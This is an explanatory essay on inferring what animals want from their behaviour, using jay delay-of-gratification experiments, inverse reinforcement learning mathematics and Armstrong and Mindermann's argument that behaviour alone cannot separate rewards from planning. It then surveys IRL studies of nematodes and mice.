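# Inferring what animals want from their behaviour when their rationality is unknown

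## Inferring an animal's goals from its behaviour

People who study animals often infer what an animal wants from what it does. To do this they also have to judge, usually without saying so, how well the animal pursues what it wants. Suppose a jay can have a small seed now or a larger one in a minute, and takes the small one. It may have preferred the small seed because food a minute away is worth little to it. Or it may have wanted the large seed and planned badly, because it cannot look a minute ahead or did not grasp that the large seed was coming. The behaviour is the same either way. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a family of machine learning methods, puts this inference into mathematical form. It takes a record of behaviour and an assumption about how the agent plans, and computes what the agent must have wanted.

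In *Waiting for a better possibility*, Schnell, Boeckle and Clayton (2022) showed ten Eurasian jays a set of drawers with a transparent top. One drawer opened at once and held bread or cheese. Another held a mealworm, which every bird had preferred in earlier tests, and opened after 5 to 320 seconds if the bird had not taken the first food. The bird could stop waiting and eat the lesser food at any time. When that food was the bird's second favourite, the longest wait ranged from 20 seconds for the least patient jay to 320 seconds for the most patient. In control trials, a Perspex sheet kept the worm out of reach even after the delay. The birds ate the lesser food sooner in these trials, so they had not simply learned to sit still in front of drawers.

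The preference tests rule out the possibility that the impatient birds liked bread as much as worms, but they do not explain why a bird that preferred worms quit after 20 seconds. Schnell and colleagues treat waiting as a measure of self-control, and they found that the jays that waited longest also did best on five tests of memory, spatial understanding and learning. That fits the idea that a bird that quits early is a poor planner. But the birds had to learn from a symbol on each drawer whether its food would become available, so a slow learner may have quit because it did not expect the worm, not because it lacked self-control. Quitting may also have been reasonable. Thom and Clayton (2014), in *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays*, note that in an uncertain world a future gain may never arrive, so an animal should give it less weight than a present one.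 They prefer the neutral term "intertemporal choice". The term "self-control" implies that the bird that ate the bread gave in to temptation.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard way to state the two readings exactly is with a Markov decision process, which describes a situation by its states, actions and transitions. A state contains everything that affects what can happen next. For the jay, this includes which food is in which drawer, how much of the wait remains and how hungry the bird is. The actions are whatever the animal can do in that state, such as eating the bread or waiting another second. The transitions give the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and the action.

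An observer who leaves something out of the state can make a steady animal look fickle. In the experiment behind *Social influences on delayed gratification in New Caledonian crows and Eurasian jays* (2023), five Eurasian jays chose between poor food now and better food later. Alone, all five reliably chose the better food. With another bird present none of them did. One jay, Godot, chose the delayed food in 13 of 16 trials alone and in 7 of 16 beside a competitor. Someone who had not noticed the second bird might conclude that Godot's tastes had changed. A likelier account is that a rival can steal food, so that waiting no longer leads where it used to, or the jay believes that it doesn't. (Theft is probably not the whole story, because the jays also became unreliable beside a bird that was no competitor.)

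Three more terms complete the model. A *policy* is the rule that gives the animal's action, or its probability of each action, in every state. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state and action according to how much the animal wants it. The *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward's value shrinks with each step of delay. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties them together. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it like this:

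$$V(s) = \max_{a}\left[\, r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \right]$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ is an action, and $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking that action in that state. $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$, and $\beta$ is the discount factor. The value $V(s)$ is the largest total discounted reward the animal can expect from $s$ onwards. It equals the immediate reward from the best action plus the discounted expected value of the next state. $V$ appears on both sides of the equation, but because $\beta$ is less than 1 there is exactly one solution. In every state, an animal that plans perfectly takes an action that attains the maximum.

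In the drawer task, let the bread be worth $b$ and the mealworm $m$, let the worm be $n$ steps away, and suppose that waiting carries no penalty and the trial ends with the meal. By the equation, each step of delay multiplies the worm's value by $\beta$, so waiting is worth $\beta^n m$ at the start. A perfect planner therefore waits when $\beta^n m$ is greater than $b$ and eats the bread when it is smaller. If a bird eats the bread, the observer can infer at most that $\beta^n m$ does not exceed $b$. The bird could discount steeply or only mildly prefer worms to bread, and a preference test that establishes only that $m$ exceeds $b$ cannot distinguish these explanations.

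The rule also implies that, under these conditions, a perfect planner that starts waiting would never give up partway. If the worm was worth waiting for at the start, it is worth more with every second that passes. Schnell and colleagues report that jays often abandoned the wait once the delay reached their personal maximum. A bird that left partway either fell short of perfect planning or was unsure how long the wait would be, in which case its growing doubt might justify leaving. The equation can't be used to tell which explanation is true, since it describes an ideal.

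The theory accounts for the gap between ideal behaviour and the jay's actual behaviour with a *planner*, which is everything that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner might solve the Bellman equation, look only three steps ahead, follow a rule of thumb such as "eat what is in front of you", work from false beliefs about the transitions, or make random slips. On the first reading, the jay has a good planner, and its reward function and discount factor favour the small seed. On the second, it has a poor planner and strongly wants the large seed. The discount factor is hard to assign to either the jay's goals or its planner, because it can represent a real preference for having food sooner or a failure to take the future into account. On Thom and Clayton's argument, it can also represent a sound estimate of the risk that the food never comes.

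### Working backwards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function is normally known at the start. A chess program, for example, gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and must find a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function from a policy. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), and two years later he and Andrew Ng developed the first algorithms.

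Inverse reinforcement learning was meant to apply to animals from the start. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) hoped the method would help with "ascertaining the reward function being optimized by a natural system", and Rawat and Rust quote them on reinforcement learning as a possible model of how humans and animals learn. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give foraging bees and singing birds as examples. Ng and Russell defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed *optimal* behaviour, so they assumed that the planner was known and perfect. Even then, they found that many reward functions would make the same policy optimal. As a rule of thumb for choosing among them, they preferred the function under which the observed policy most clearly outperforms the alternatives.

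Most later methods follow the same basic loop. The researcher proposes a reward function, computes how an agent with the assumed planner would behave under it, compares that with the animal's recorded behaviour, and adjusts the reward function until the two match as closely as possible. If the assumed planner is wrong, the reward function is adjusted to make up for the error. For example, if a bird misses worms because it cannot count seconds, but the planner assumes it can, the fitted reward function will place too little value on worms.

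Given that risk, a cautious observer might prefer to record only the policy. One can tabulate what jays do at each delay, or train a program to imitate them, without any view about what they want. Rawat and Rust point out that in economics, a model must assume that people are rational to infer their preferences, but not to summarise their behaviour. Inferring a reward function therefore needs justification, and its defenders give two reasons for doing it.

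Knowing an animal's goals can help predict its behaviour in new conditions. A policy, the rule that links each situation to an action, is tied to the environment in which the animal formed it. Arora and Doshi (2018) observe in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a slight change in the transitions, meaning how actions change the environment, is likely to make a learned policy useless, whereas the reward function carries over. If a jay waits because it wants worms, it should go to the far side of the aviary when the worms are moved there. A record of which drawers it chose before would not predict this. Gomes-Ng, Gray and Cowie (2024) note that blue jays, monkeys, humans and rats take a smaller, sooner reward over a larger, later one when the two are offered together, but prefer the larger, later one in equivalent tasks about whether to leave a feeding place. A theory of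 what a blue jay wants should account for both results, but it will do so only if the inferred reward function is correct, because two functions that fit equally well in one cage can give different predictions in another.

The second reason is evaluation. A reward function ranks outcomes by the animal's own preferences, including outcomes it has never had the chance to choose. Economists already use inferred preferences in this way. Rawat and Rust describe work by Gillingham and colleagues (2022) on Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that economists could not tell from past records how Danes would respond to a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues inferred car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other rates. They concluded that a lower tax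 on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide pollution. A farmer considering a kind of housing that no hen has yet lived in would like to run the same calculation for hens.

The Danish result depends on how closely Danes choose cars the way the model assumes, and there are ways to check this with people. Inferences about animals depend more on an assumption about how they choose, and there is less evidence to support it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have proved that behaviour alone cannot separate what an agent wants from how it plans, so more behavioural data cannot replace the assumption.

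### Delivered reward, reward function and welfare

The word "reward" has a different meaning in the animal laboratory, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. When a psychologist says that a jay received its reward, the reward is a mealworm. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) uses the word in this sense, for objects that induce learning, approach, choices and emotions. Textbook accounts of reinforcement learning encourage the confusion. They describe the agent as receiving a reward signal from the environment after each action, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science does, and readers can easily picture that signal as a food pellet.

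In IRL, the reward is a number that nobody observes. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, attributes the whole difficulty to this, because the data contain states, actions and next states, but never rewards. A log of jay trials also lacks rewards in this sense. It records exactly which bird got which worm, but not how much the bird wanted it. That can vary while the worm stays the same, as it presumably does between a hungry jay and a full one.

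Jaylo, one of the ten jays, shows how little we can infer about what a bird wants from the food it is given. Partway through the experiment, she stopped eating bread in the control trials, where the worm was visible but out of reach, even though the bread had not changed. Perhaps she no longer liked bread, which would be a change in her reward function. Or perhaps she still liked it but was holding out for a worm she was never going to get, which would be a mistake in planning. Schnell and colleagues had to drop her results for bread from the analysis, because the comparison made sense only for birds that would eat it.

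An animal's welfare, meaning how well its life goes for it, is a separate question from what it wants. A dog that eats chocolate and falls ill presumably wants not to be ill and does not know what chocolate does, so its mistake is in its beliefs, which belong to the planner. A Pacific salmon that swims upriver to spawn and dies there is a better example of how wants and welfare could differ. Its reward function may well put spawning above everything else, and it may pursue that end very efficiently. Whether the journey is good *for the salmon* depends on what welfare is. The salmon does well if welfare consists in getting what one wants, but it may do very badly if welfare consists in pleasure and the absence of suffering, and a perfect reconstruction of its reward function would not reveal that. Someone who infers rewards in order to protect welfare therefore needs a further argument connecting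 the two.

People who want AI systems to give weight to animals have recently taken up these questions. Tse, Moret, Ziesche and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Alignment: The Case for Including Animals* that proposals to make AI follow human intentions, preferences or values largely disregard other species. Ziesche (2023) lists identifying animals' values and interests as the first challenge of including them. Unlike a driver using a navigation system, a jay can't say when its wishes have been misjudged. An observer can only watch more of its behaviour, and one who is wrong about its planner will misread the new behaviour in the same way as the old.

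## Why behaviour alone does not fix the reward

Suppose an observer has watched a jay long enough to know, for every state the bird could be in, how likely it is to take each action and what each action leads to. What the observer can infer about the bird's reward function still depends on what they may assume about its planner. If they know nothing about the planner, every reward function fits the behaviour. Knowing the planner narrows the choice, but more than one reward function still fits, and some of the differences between those that fit are harmless.

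### With a known planner

If a jay plans perfectly, doubling all its rewards doesn't change the best action in any state, so its choices can't reveal the change. This matters little, because the two reward functions rank outcomes in the same order and differ only in their units, like prices in pounds and in pence. But it does make it harder to compare birds. If two jays both wait for a mealworm, their waiting doesn't show which of them wants it more.

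A less obvious change is called potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the best policy stays the best when the reward changes from $r$ to

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} h(s')\,p(s' \mid s,a) - h(s)$$

The potential $h$ assigns an arbitrary number to each state. At each step, the transformation subtracts the potential of the state the animal leaves from the reward and adds the discounted potential of the state it reaches. The first step adds $-h(s_0) + \beta h(s_1)$, the next adds $-\beta h(s_1) + \beta^2 h(s_2)$, and so on. Over a long run, everything cancels except $-h(s_0)$, which depends only on where the animal started, so it can't make one policy better than another.

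Shaping can nevertheless greatly change what the animal appears to want. Consider a jay with a discount factor of 0.9 that can eat bread worth 1 now or wait four steps for a mealworm worth 3. Waiting is worth $0.9^4 \times 3$, or about 1.97, so it waits. Now let $h$ be 3 in the state where the worm's drawer has opened, and 0 everywhere else. Under the new reward function, eating the worm is worth nothing and the last step of the wait is worth 2.7, so the bird enjoys the end of the wait and has no interest in the mealworm. From the start, waiting is still worth $0.9^3 \times 2.7$, or about 1.97, so the bird behaves exactly as before.

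The two reward functions lead to different predictions when the transitions change. If a jay knows that waiting will not bring it a worm, it will eat the bread if it wants worms, but wait anyway if it likes the last moment of waiting. In Schnell and colleagues' control trials, the jays settled sooner for the lesser food when the worm was out of reach, which is evidence against a taste for waiting. As Rawat and Rust note, shaped rewards in general also lead to different predictions when the transitions change, so experiments in several environments can narrow the choice.

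Rescaling and shaping are the only changes to the reward that are guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment. When a perfect planner acts in a single known environment, even more rewards fit its behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that if the reward is the same everywhere, every action is optimal, including whatever the animal did. A reward of 1 for each thing the jay does and 0 for everything else also makes its behaviour optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task.

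An animal whose choices vary reveals more about what it wants, provided the inconsistency has a known form. The usual assumption is *noisy rationality*, which means the animal chooses better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value.

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')}$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for the action plus the discounted value of what follows. If a jay eats the bread on 80 per cent of trials and waits on 20 per cent, the value of eating exceeds the value of waiting by $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39. The observer has now learned by how much one action beats the other, which a perfect planner would never have revealed. (This takes the amount of noise as known. Otherwise the trouble with units returns, because strong wants pursued carelessly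 produce the same choices as weak wants pursued carefully.)

The observer still learns only the difference between action values. Shaping subtracts $h(s)$ from the value of every action in state $s$, so the same factor appears in the numerator and denominator of the formula and cancels. Kang presents this proof and its converse, which states that for a fixed discount factor and fixed transitions, two reward functions give the same noisily rational policy only if they differ by shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite lists of states to continuous ones.

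Some ambiguity has to remain because the reward function contains more free numbers than the policy. Suppose the jay's world has 10 states, with 2 actions in each. The policy contains 10 free numbers, because the probabilities of the two actions in each state must add up to 1. The reward function contains 20. Even if the observer knows everything else, 10 numbers are missing, one for each state, and they correspond to the 10 values of $h$. Often the observer also doesn't know the discount factor or the beliefs about transitions that the jay acts on. For each of the 20 combinations of state and action, the jay needs a probability for each of 10 next states. Nine of those are free, so its beliefs add another 180 unknowns. With the discount factor, the observer has to recover 201 unknowns from 10 numbers.

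Cao and colleagues describe all the solutions for a noisily rational animal whose discount factor and beliefs the observer knows. Choose any numbers $v(s)$ for how good each state is for the animal. There is then exactly one reward function that yields both those values and the observed policy:

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

The simplest choice is to make $v$ zero everywhere, which leaves $r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$, the logarithm of how often the animal takes each action in each state. This reward always reproduces the behaviour, because when $v$ is zero the value of each action is its reward, and the exponential of $\log \pi$ is $\pi$. For the jay above, eating bread gets $\log 0.8$, or −0.22, and waiting gets $\log 0.2$, or −1.61. The same method works for any creature that takes every action some of the time, and it requires knowing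 only how often the creature takes each one. The resulting reward fits the behaviour perfectly without explaining it, so a perfect fit is not in itself a reason to believe a reward function.

Even this depends on the noise having the assumed form. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) replaces noisy rationality with the weaker assumption that the agent is a no-regret learner, meaning its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero as it learns. In general, an observer can then infer only which action the agent prefers in each state, not how the other actions compare. This is discouraging for laboratory work, where animals are often still learning the task.

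### With an unknown planner

In all of this, the observer knew the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without that knowledge. They had people in mind, whose planning departs from rationality in systematic ways. A planner $p$ takes a reward function $R$ and produces a policy, written $p(R)$. Together, $p$ and $R$ form a *planner-reward pair*, which is *compatible* with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly, in every state, and ask which pairs are compatible with it.

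Armstrong and Mindermann prove (Theorem 1) that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof takes one line, because the planner can produce $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Conversely, if a planner can produce the policy at all, some reward function makes it do so. They call both proofs trivial, and they are, but it follows that a jay's behaviour alone is compatible with the jay loving mealworms, hating them, or being strongly interested in the colour of the drawers.

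More observation doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the jay's full policy. Moving the jay to another cage doesn't help either if the observer counts the cage as part of the state. The policy then includes what the jay would do in each cage, and the planner from the proof reproduces all of it. The ambiguity from reward shaping is easier to reduce, because an observer who knows the planner can remove much of it by changing the transitions.

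What does this ignorance cost someone who has to act on the animal's behalf? The measure is *regret*, the amount of reward lost by following a policy other than the best one for the true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a result from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, who studied machines that receive false readings of their reward. For any policy $\pi$,

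$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

For every policy, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest loss that any policy could have under any reward function.

The proof compares a reward function with its negative. It uses the reward function with the widest gap between the best policy, which earns $M$, and the worst, which earns $m$. A keeper who looks after the jay follows some policy that earns $G$, and so loses $M - G$ compared with the best policy. If the sign of every reward is reversed, the worst policy becomes the best and earns $-m$, while the keeper's policy earns $-G$, so the keeper loses $G - m$. The two losses add up to $M - m$, so one of them must be at least half of that. By Theorem 1, the jay's behaviour is compatible with both reward functions, so the keeper can't rule out the one with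 the larger loss.

Suppose the keeper must put the jay in one of two aviaries, one worth 1 to the bird and the other worth −1, with no idea which is which. Choosing either one risks a loss of 2. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1, and no other method does better in the worst case. A keeper who thinks one aviary is much more likely to suit jays can expect to do better than a coin, but by Theorem 1 that judgement can't come from the behaviour alone.

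### Three sensible accounts of one jay

Behaviour alone does not fix the reward even when every candidate planner is biologically plausible. The proof uses a planner that is not. No biologist would propose a jay whose brain ignores everything it wants, so the theorem on its own might seem to have little bearing on real animals.

Suppose a jay can eat a piece of bread worth 1 now or wait four steps for a mealworm worth 3, and it takes the bread. It may discount the future, in which case the worm is worth $3\beta^4$ at the start, which is less than 1 if the discount factor $\beta$ is below about 0.76. Or it may not discount but plan fewer than four steps ahead, so it doesn't take the worm into account. Or it may foresee the worm and value it in full, but dislike waiting. If each step of waiting reduces its reward by $c$, waiting for the worm is worth $3 - 4c$, which is less than 1 when $c$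 is above 0.5.

Suppose the keeper removes the bread, so the jay has to wait for the worm. Whether this makes the jay better off, by its own reward function, depends on which account of its behaviour is correct.

| Why the jay takes the bread | When this fits | Result of making it wait |
|---|---|---|
| It discounts the future | Discount factor below about 0.76 | At 0.7, it loses 0.28 |
| It has short foresight | Foresight of fewer than 4 steps | It gains 2 |
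| It dislikes waiting | Cost above 0.5 a step | At 0.75, it loses 1 |

With a discount factor of 0.7, the short-sighted jay values the worm at $0.7^4 \times 3$, or 0.72, compared with 1 for the bread. If it gives up the bread and waits for the worm, it exchanges something worth 1 for something worth 3. The jay that dislikes waiting loses 0.75 four times during the same wait, which cancels the worm's value of 3, so it ends with a net reward of 0 and no bread.

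The discounting jay's case is less clear than the table suggests, because its discount factor may be part of its planner rather than part of what it wants. If so, the correct calculation omits the discount factor, and the jay gains 2, the same as the short-sighted jay.

Discounting and a dislike of waiting can also combine to explain the choice. A jay with a discount factor of 0.9 would wait if waiting carried no penalty, but it takes the bread if the penalty is more than about 0.28 a step. A jay that neither discounts nor minds waiting also takes the bread if it thinks the worm will arrive less than one time in three. If it is wrong about that, making it wait would benefit it. Experiments that vary the delay or the size of the worm can separate some of these explanations, but only because someone has already narrowed the list to a few candidates using assumptions that didn't come from behaviour.

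### Why short descriptions do not help

Scientists often have many hypotheses that fit the data, and they commonly prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. This rule normally deals with results like Theorem 1. For example, a complicated curve can always be drawn through any set of points, but people still draw straight lines. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is their argument that the razor fails here.

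They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of the thing in question. Then they construct three pairs that fit any policy $\pi$ whatever:

- An *indifferent* planner with a reward of zero for everything. The jay wants nothing and simply does what it does.
- A *greedy* planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for whatever $\pi$ prescribes and 0 for anything else. The jay's only desire is to behave exactly as it behaves.
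- An *anti-greedy* planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the greedy jay's rewards with a minus sign. The jay detests each thing it does, and for that reason does it.

These pairs are *degenerate*, meaning that they fit the behaviour trivially and provide no useful information about what the animal wants. They are also at most slightly longer than the shortest compatible pair. Running that pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy, so a program only slightly longer than the pair's can generate the policy. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs.

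The same method yields an opposite for any sensible account of an animal. It reverses the sign of every reward and makes the planner reverse the signs back before planning. The two reversals cancel, so the policy stays the same. If the original jay wants worms and is fairly good at getting them, the reversed jay hates worms and is just as good at getting them. In the table above, the reversed version of the short-sighted jay loses 2 when the keeper makes it wait. The programs for the two versions differ by a couple of minus signs.

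To prove these two results, Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list take little code. They need this assumption because the length of a program depends on the language, and one could invent a language in which the correct pair takes a single symbol and every other pair takes a million. They leave it to intuition how little code is enough, but ordinary programming languages meet the condition easily.

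Variations on the razor also fail to fix the reward. Favouring simple reward functions does not exclude the indifferent jay, which has the simplest one possible, and favouring simple planners does not exclude the greedy jay, whose planner is about as simple as planners get. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the indifferent jay either, since its program runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three, but an observer could still divide the states into two groups and use the indifferent pair in one and the greedy pair in the other. We would learn no more about what the jay wants from this hybrid than from its parts.

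Assuming that the animal is rational does not fix the reward either. The greedy jay is rational, since it always gets the highest reward available to it. To exclude it, the observer has to restrict what a jay can want, perhaps by allowing rewards only for outcomes such as food and not for actions themselves. This restriction seems reasonable for jays, but it is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, an assumption about what counts as wanted or rational that can't be learned from observing behaviour. It also doesn't help the observer tell a short-sighted jay from one that dislikes waiting.

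So far, the sensible pair might still be as short as the degenerate ones. Occam's razor would favour the degenerate pairs over it only if sensible pairs are longer. Armstrong and Mindermann did not prove this. They state it as Conjecture 9 and describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative. Those arguments start from the complexity of human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of human planning has to include the size of this bias, and of hundreds of others, in each situation.

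They also argue that the policy doesn't determine what counts as a bias. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles, many people break a standard rule of decision theory. People disagree about which answers are rational, and some change their minds when they hear the arguments. Separating wants from mistakes requires taking a side on such questions, which they think adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain. Finally, people have thought about human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to make this separation.

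### Kokotajlo's objection

In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that none of this shows Occam's razor to be insufficient. Suppose the sensible pair is the shortest way to generate the policy. The degenerate pairs contain the policy, so the shortest program for any of them would have to contain the sensible pair plus a little extra. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, and Occam's razor would favour the sensible pair. Everything Armstrong and Mindermann proved is consistent with this, and their qualitative arguments don't rule it out either. The complexity of human biases shows that the sensible pair is long, but the policy those biases produce may be just as long, unless some shorter program can generate it.

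He also thought the argument proved too much, because it would imply that the razor fails in physics too, which few people believe. Physicists explain the history of the universe by initial conditions and laws. One could instead propose empty initial conditions and a law that lists everything that happens, or initial conditions that contain the whole of history and laws that do nothing. Both are easy to construct from the history, just as the degenerate pairs are easy to construct from the policy.

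Armstrong replied to the physics comparison that physicists want predictions, including predictions about experiments nobody has run. Someone who knew the complete policy could already make every prediction, but would still have to split the policy into wants and planning. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* develops the contrast. If two physical theories always make identical predictions, no data can change their relative probability, but this doesn't matter because either theory will serve. Two accounts of what a jay wants and how it plans can also always make identical predictions, but a keeper who wants to give the bird what it wants will do opposite things depending on which account is true.

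This reply seems right about the sign-reversed pair. Kokotajlo could answer that the original is still shorter by two minus signs, so the razor should prefer it. If each extra binary digit of program halves a hypothesis's probability, even ten digits would give odds of about a thousand to one. But when the difference is so small, which hypothesis is shorter depends on the programming language. Control engineers usually write down costs for a machine to minimise, not rewards for it to maximise, and in a language built for them the original could be the one with extra minus signs. A programming convention would be an odd reason to conclude that jays like mealworms, and more data can never overturn the preference it creates.

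The exchange between Armstrong and Kokotajlo did not settle Conjecture 9. Armstrong argued that the sensible pair contains a record of how far each action falls short of what the animal wants, which the degenerate pairs lack. For the indifferent and greedy jays the shortfall is always zero, and for the anti-greedy jay it is the same at every step. A program that can produce both the policy and an intricate record of mistakes should be longer than one that produces only the policy. Kokotajlo answered that this assumes what is in dispute, because if the sensible pair is the shortest route to the policy, the record of mistakes adds no length. Armstrong granted that this was possible but said nobody had found such a route. The failure to find one is weak evidence, since nobody has a complete human policy to search. Kokotajlo also suspected that the razor was insufficient, partly because he thought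 the shortest description of a person probably has many parts, which don't divide neatly into a planner and a reward function.

### From people to animals

Theorem 1, the regret bound and the results on short descriptions hold for any policy, whether it belongs to a person, a jay or a thermostat. Conjecture 9 is harder to apply to animals, because the argument for it relies on human biases and on human judgements about those biases.

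A nematode, a roundworm about a millimetre long with some 300 nerve cells, crawls towards food it can smell. A sensible account might give it a reward that rises with the strength of the smell, and a planner that keeps it going while the smell gets stronger and turns it when the smell weakens. The whole account might fit in a few lines, so it is hard to believe the claim that the sensible pair of reward and planner must be much longer than the alternatives.

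The degenerate pairs stay simple for a nematode too, though, and one of them has an advantage. "Keep going while the smell gets stronger, turn when it weakens" is already a complete policy, so an observer can pair it with a reward of zero without having to describe a reward for smell. For a creature this simple, Occam's razor probably favours the account on which it wants nothing. That account isn't obviously absurd, as it would be for a person, and some people believe it. Others think a nematode wants food in some minimal sense, and they would call the same pair degenerate. The length of the description can't settle this, because both sides agree about everything the nematode does.

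A jay is somewhere in between. Its behaviour depends on what it has learned, how hungry it is and who is watching, and "it wants the mealworm" may well be part of the shortest summary of what it does across thousands of situations. That would be the case Kokotajlo had in mind. But a line or two of extra code would turn that summary into a description of a jay with no wants, or of one that hates mealworms.

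Armstrong and Mindermann's point about human judgement may apply even more strongly to animals than to people. They define a reasonable pair as one that fits human judgements about rationality, and they note that people's judgements of one another often agree, but people have had less practice at judging jays. Two experienced keepers could watch the same jay discount steeply and disagree about whether this is a preference or a failure of rationality, and the jay's behaviour would not show either of them to be wrong.

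Researchers who work with people or machines have a way round this that is mostly unavailable for animals. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) acknowledges that methods based on behaviour alone must make strong assumptions about how rewards lead to actions. It proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is known, or where someone can label it, and using those examples to learn how to infer reward from behaviour. A person can be asked to fetch the red cup, so the observer knows roughly what that person is trying to do, but an experimenter can't assign a jay a goal in this way.

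## What current methods assume about how animals plan

Experimenters can't assign an animal a goal, so to infer its reward function from its behaviour they have to assume a planner for it. The rewards that researchers have published for worms, rats, pigeons, seabirds and mice all depend on this assumption. Most of the planners are versions of noisy rationality, in which the animal takes better actions more often. They differ in what the animal can sense, how steeply it discounts the future and what its rewards can depend on.

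### Worms on a temperature gradient

Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, raised nematodes at 20°C, some with plenty of food and some with none. They put 80 to 150 worms at a time on an agar plate that was warmer at one end. The plates ran from 14 to 20°C, 17 to 23°C or 20 to 26°C, and software tracked each worm for an hour. The fed worms gathered around 20°C, the temperature at which they had last found food, while the starved worms avoided that temperature.

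In the model, a worm that makes no effort keeps crawling in roughly the direction it was already going, and steering away from that course has a cost. If $P(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that an unsteered worm passes from state $s$ to state $s'$, the real worm does so with probability

$$\pi(s' \mid s) \propto P(s' \mid s)\, e^{v(s')}$$

Here $v(s')$ is the value of the next state, meaning the rewards the worm can expect from there on, minus a penalty for the steering needed to get them. A state consists of a temperature and its rate of change, both of which worms can sense. It does not include the worm's position on the plate, which the worm cannot know. There is no discount factor, so a reward counts the same however far off it is. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the values that made the recorded movements most probable, while penalising abrupt differences in value between similar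 states, and then calculated the rewards from those values.

For fed worms, the value was highest at a steady 20°C. Below 20°C it was higher when the worm was warming up, and above 20°C when it was cooling down, so these worms were using the change in temperature to navigate. They also tended to crawl along lines of constant temperature. For starved worms, the value dipped at 20°C, and they escaped that temperature without using the rate of change. A model with both temperature and its rate of change predicted the fed worms' movements better than one with temperature alone, and simulated worms with the inferred values converged on about 20°C.

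All these values are relative to the unsteered worm. Someone who took the worm's observed movements as its default would conclude that the worm is indifferent, with $v$ the same everywhere and zero reward, and would predict exactly the same movements. Crawling straight ahead is a much more sensible default, but it is an assumption about worms' bodies that the researchers did not derive from the data. They say that the mathematics would have allowed other choices.

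In one experiment, the researchers destroyed a pair of nerve cells called AFD, which the worm uses to sense changes in temperature. The altered worms headed for the cold, and the inferred value rose steadily as the temperature fell. Perhaps a worm without AFD cells does want to be cold, or perhaps it wants to be at 20°C and can't find it. The model can't separate these explanations because it gives every worm the same senses and planner, so it represents any change in behaviour as a change in values.

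### Mice in a labyrinth

Much of the later work uses one set of recordings that Rosenberg and colleagues published in 2021. They let mice run in the dark for seven hours through a labyrinth whose corridor forks six times, giving 127 positions and 64 dead ends. Ten of the mice were thirsty, and a port at one dead end gave them a drink at most once every 90 seconds. Ten others were not deprived of water, and their labyrinth had no port.

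Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, argued that no single reward function could describe these mice, because a mouse gets tired, loses its thirst or becomes curious. They let the reward vary with time:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_{k} \alpha_{k,t}\, u_k(s)$$

Each $u_k$ is a "goal map" that gives a fixed number to every position in the labyrinth, and $\alpha_{k,t}$ is the weight of that map at time $t$, which can change only slowly. The planner maximises discounted reward while keeping its choices as varied as it can, an assumption known as maximum causal entropy. Ashwood and colleagues chose the discount factor that best predicted runs left out of the fitting. The model has no separate parameter for noise, because larger weights have the same effect as less noise.

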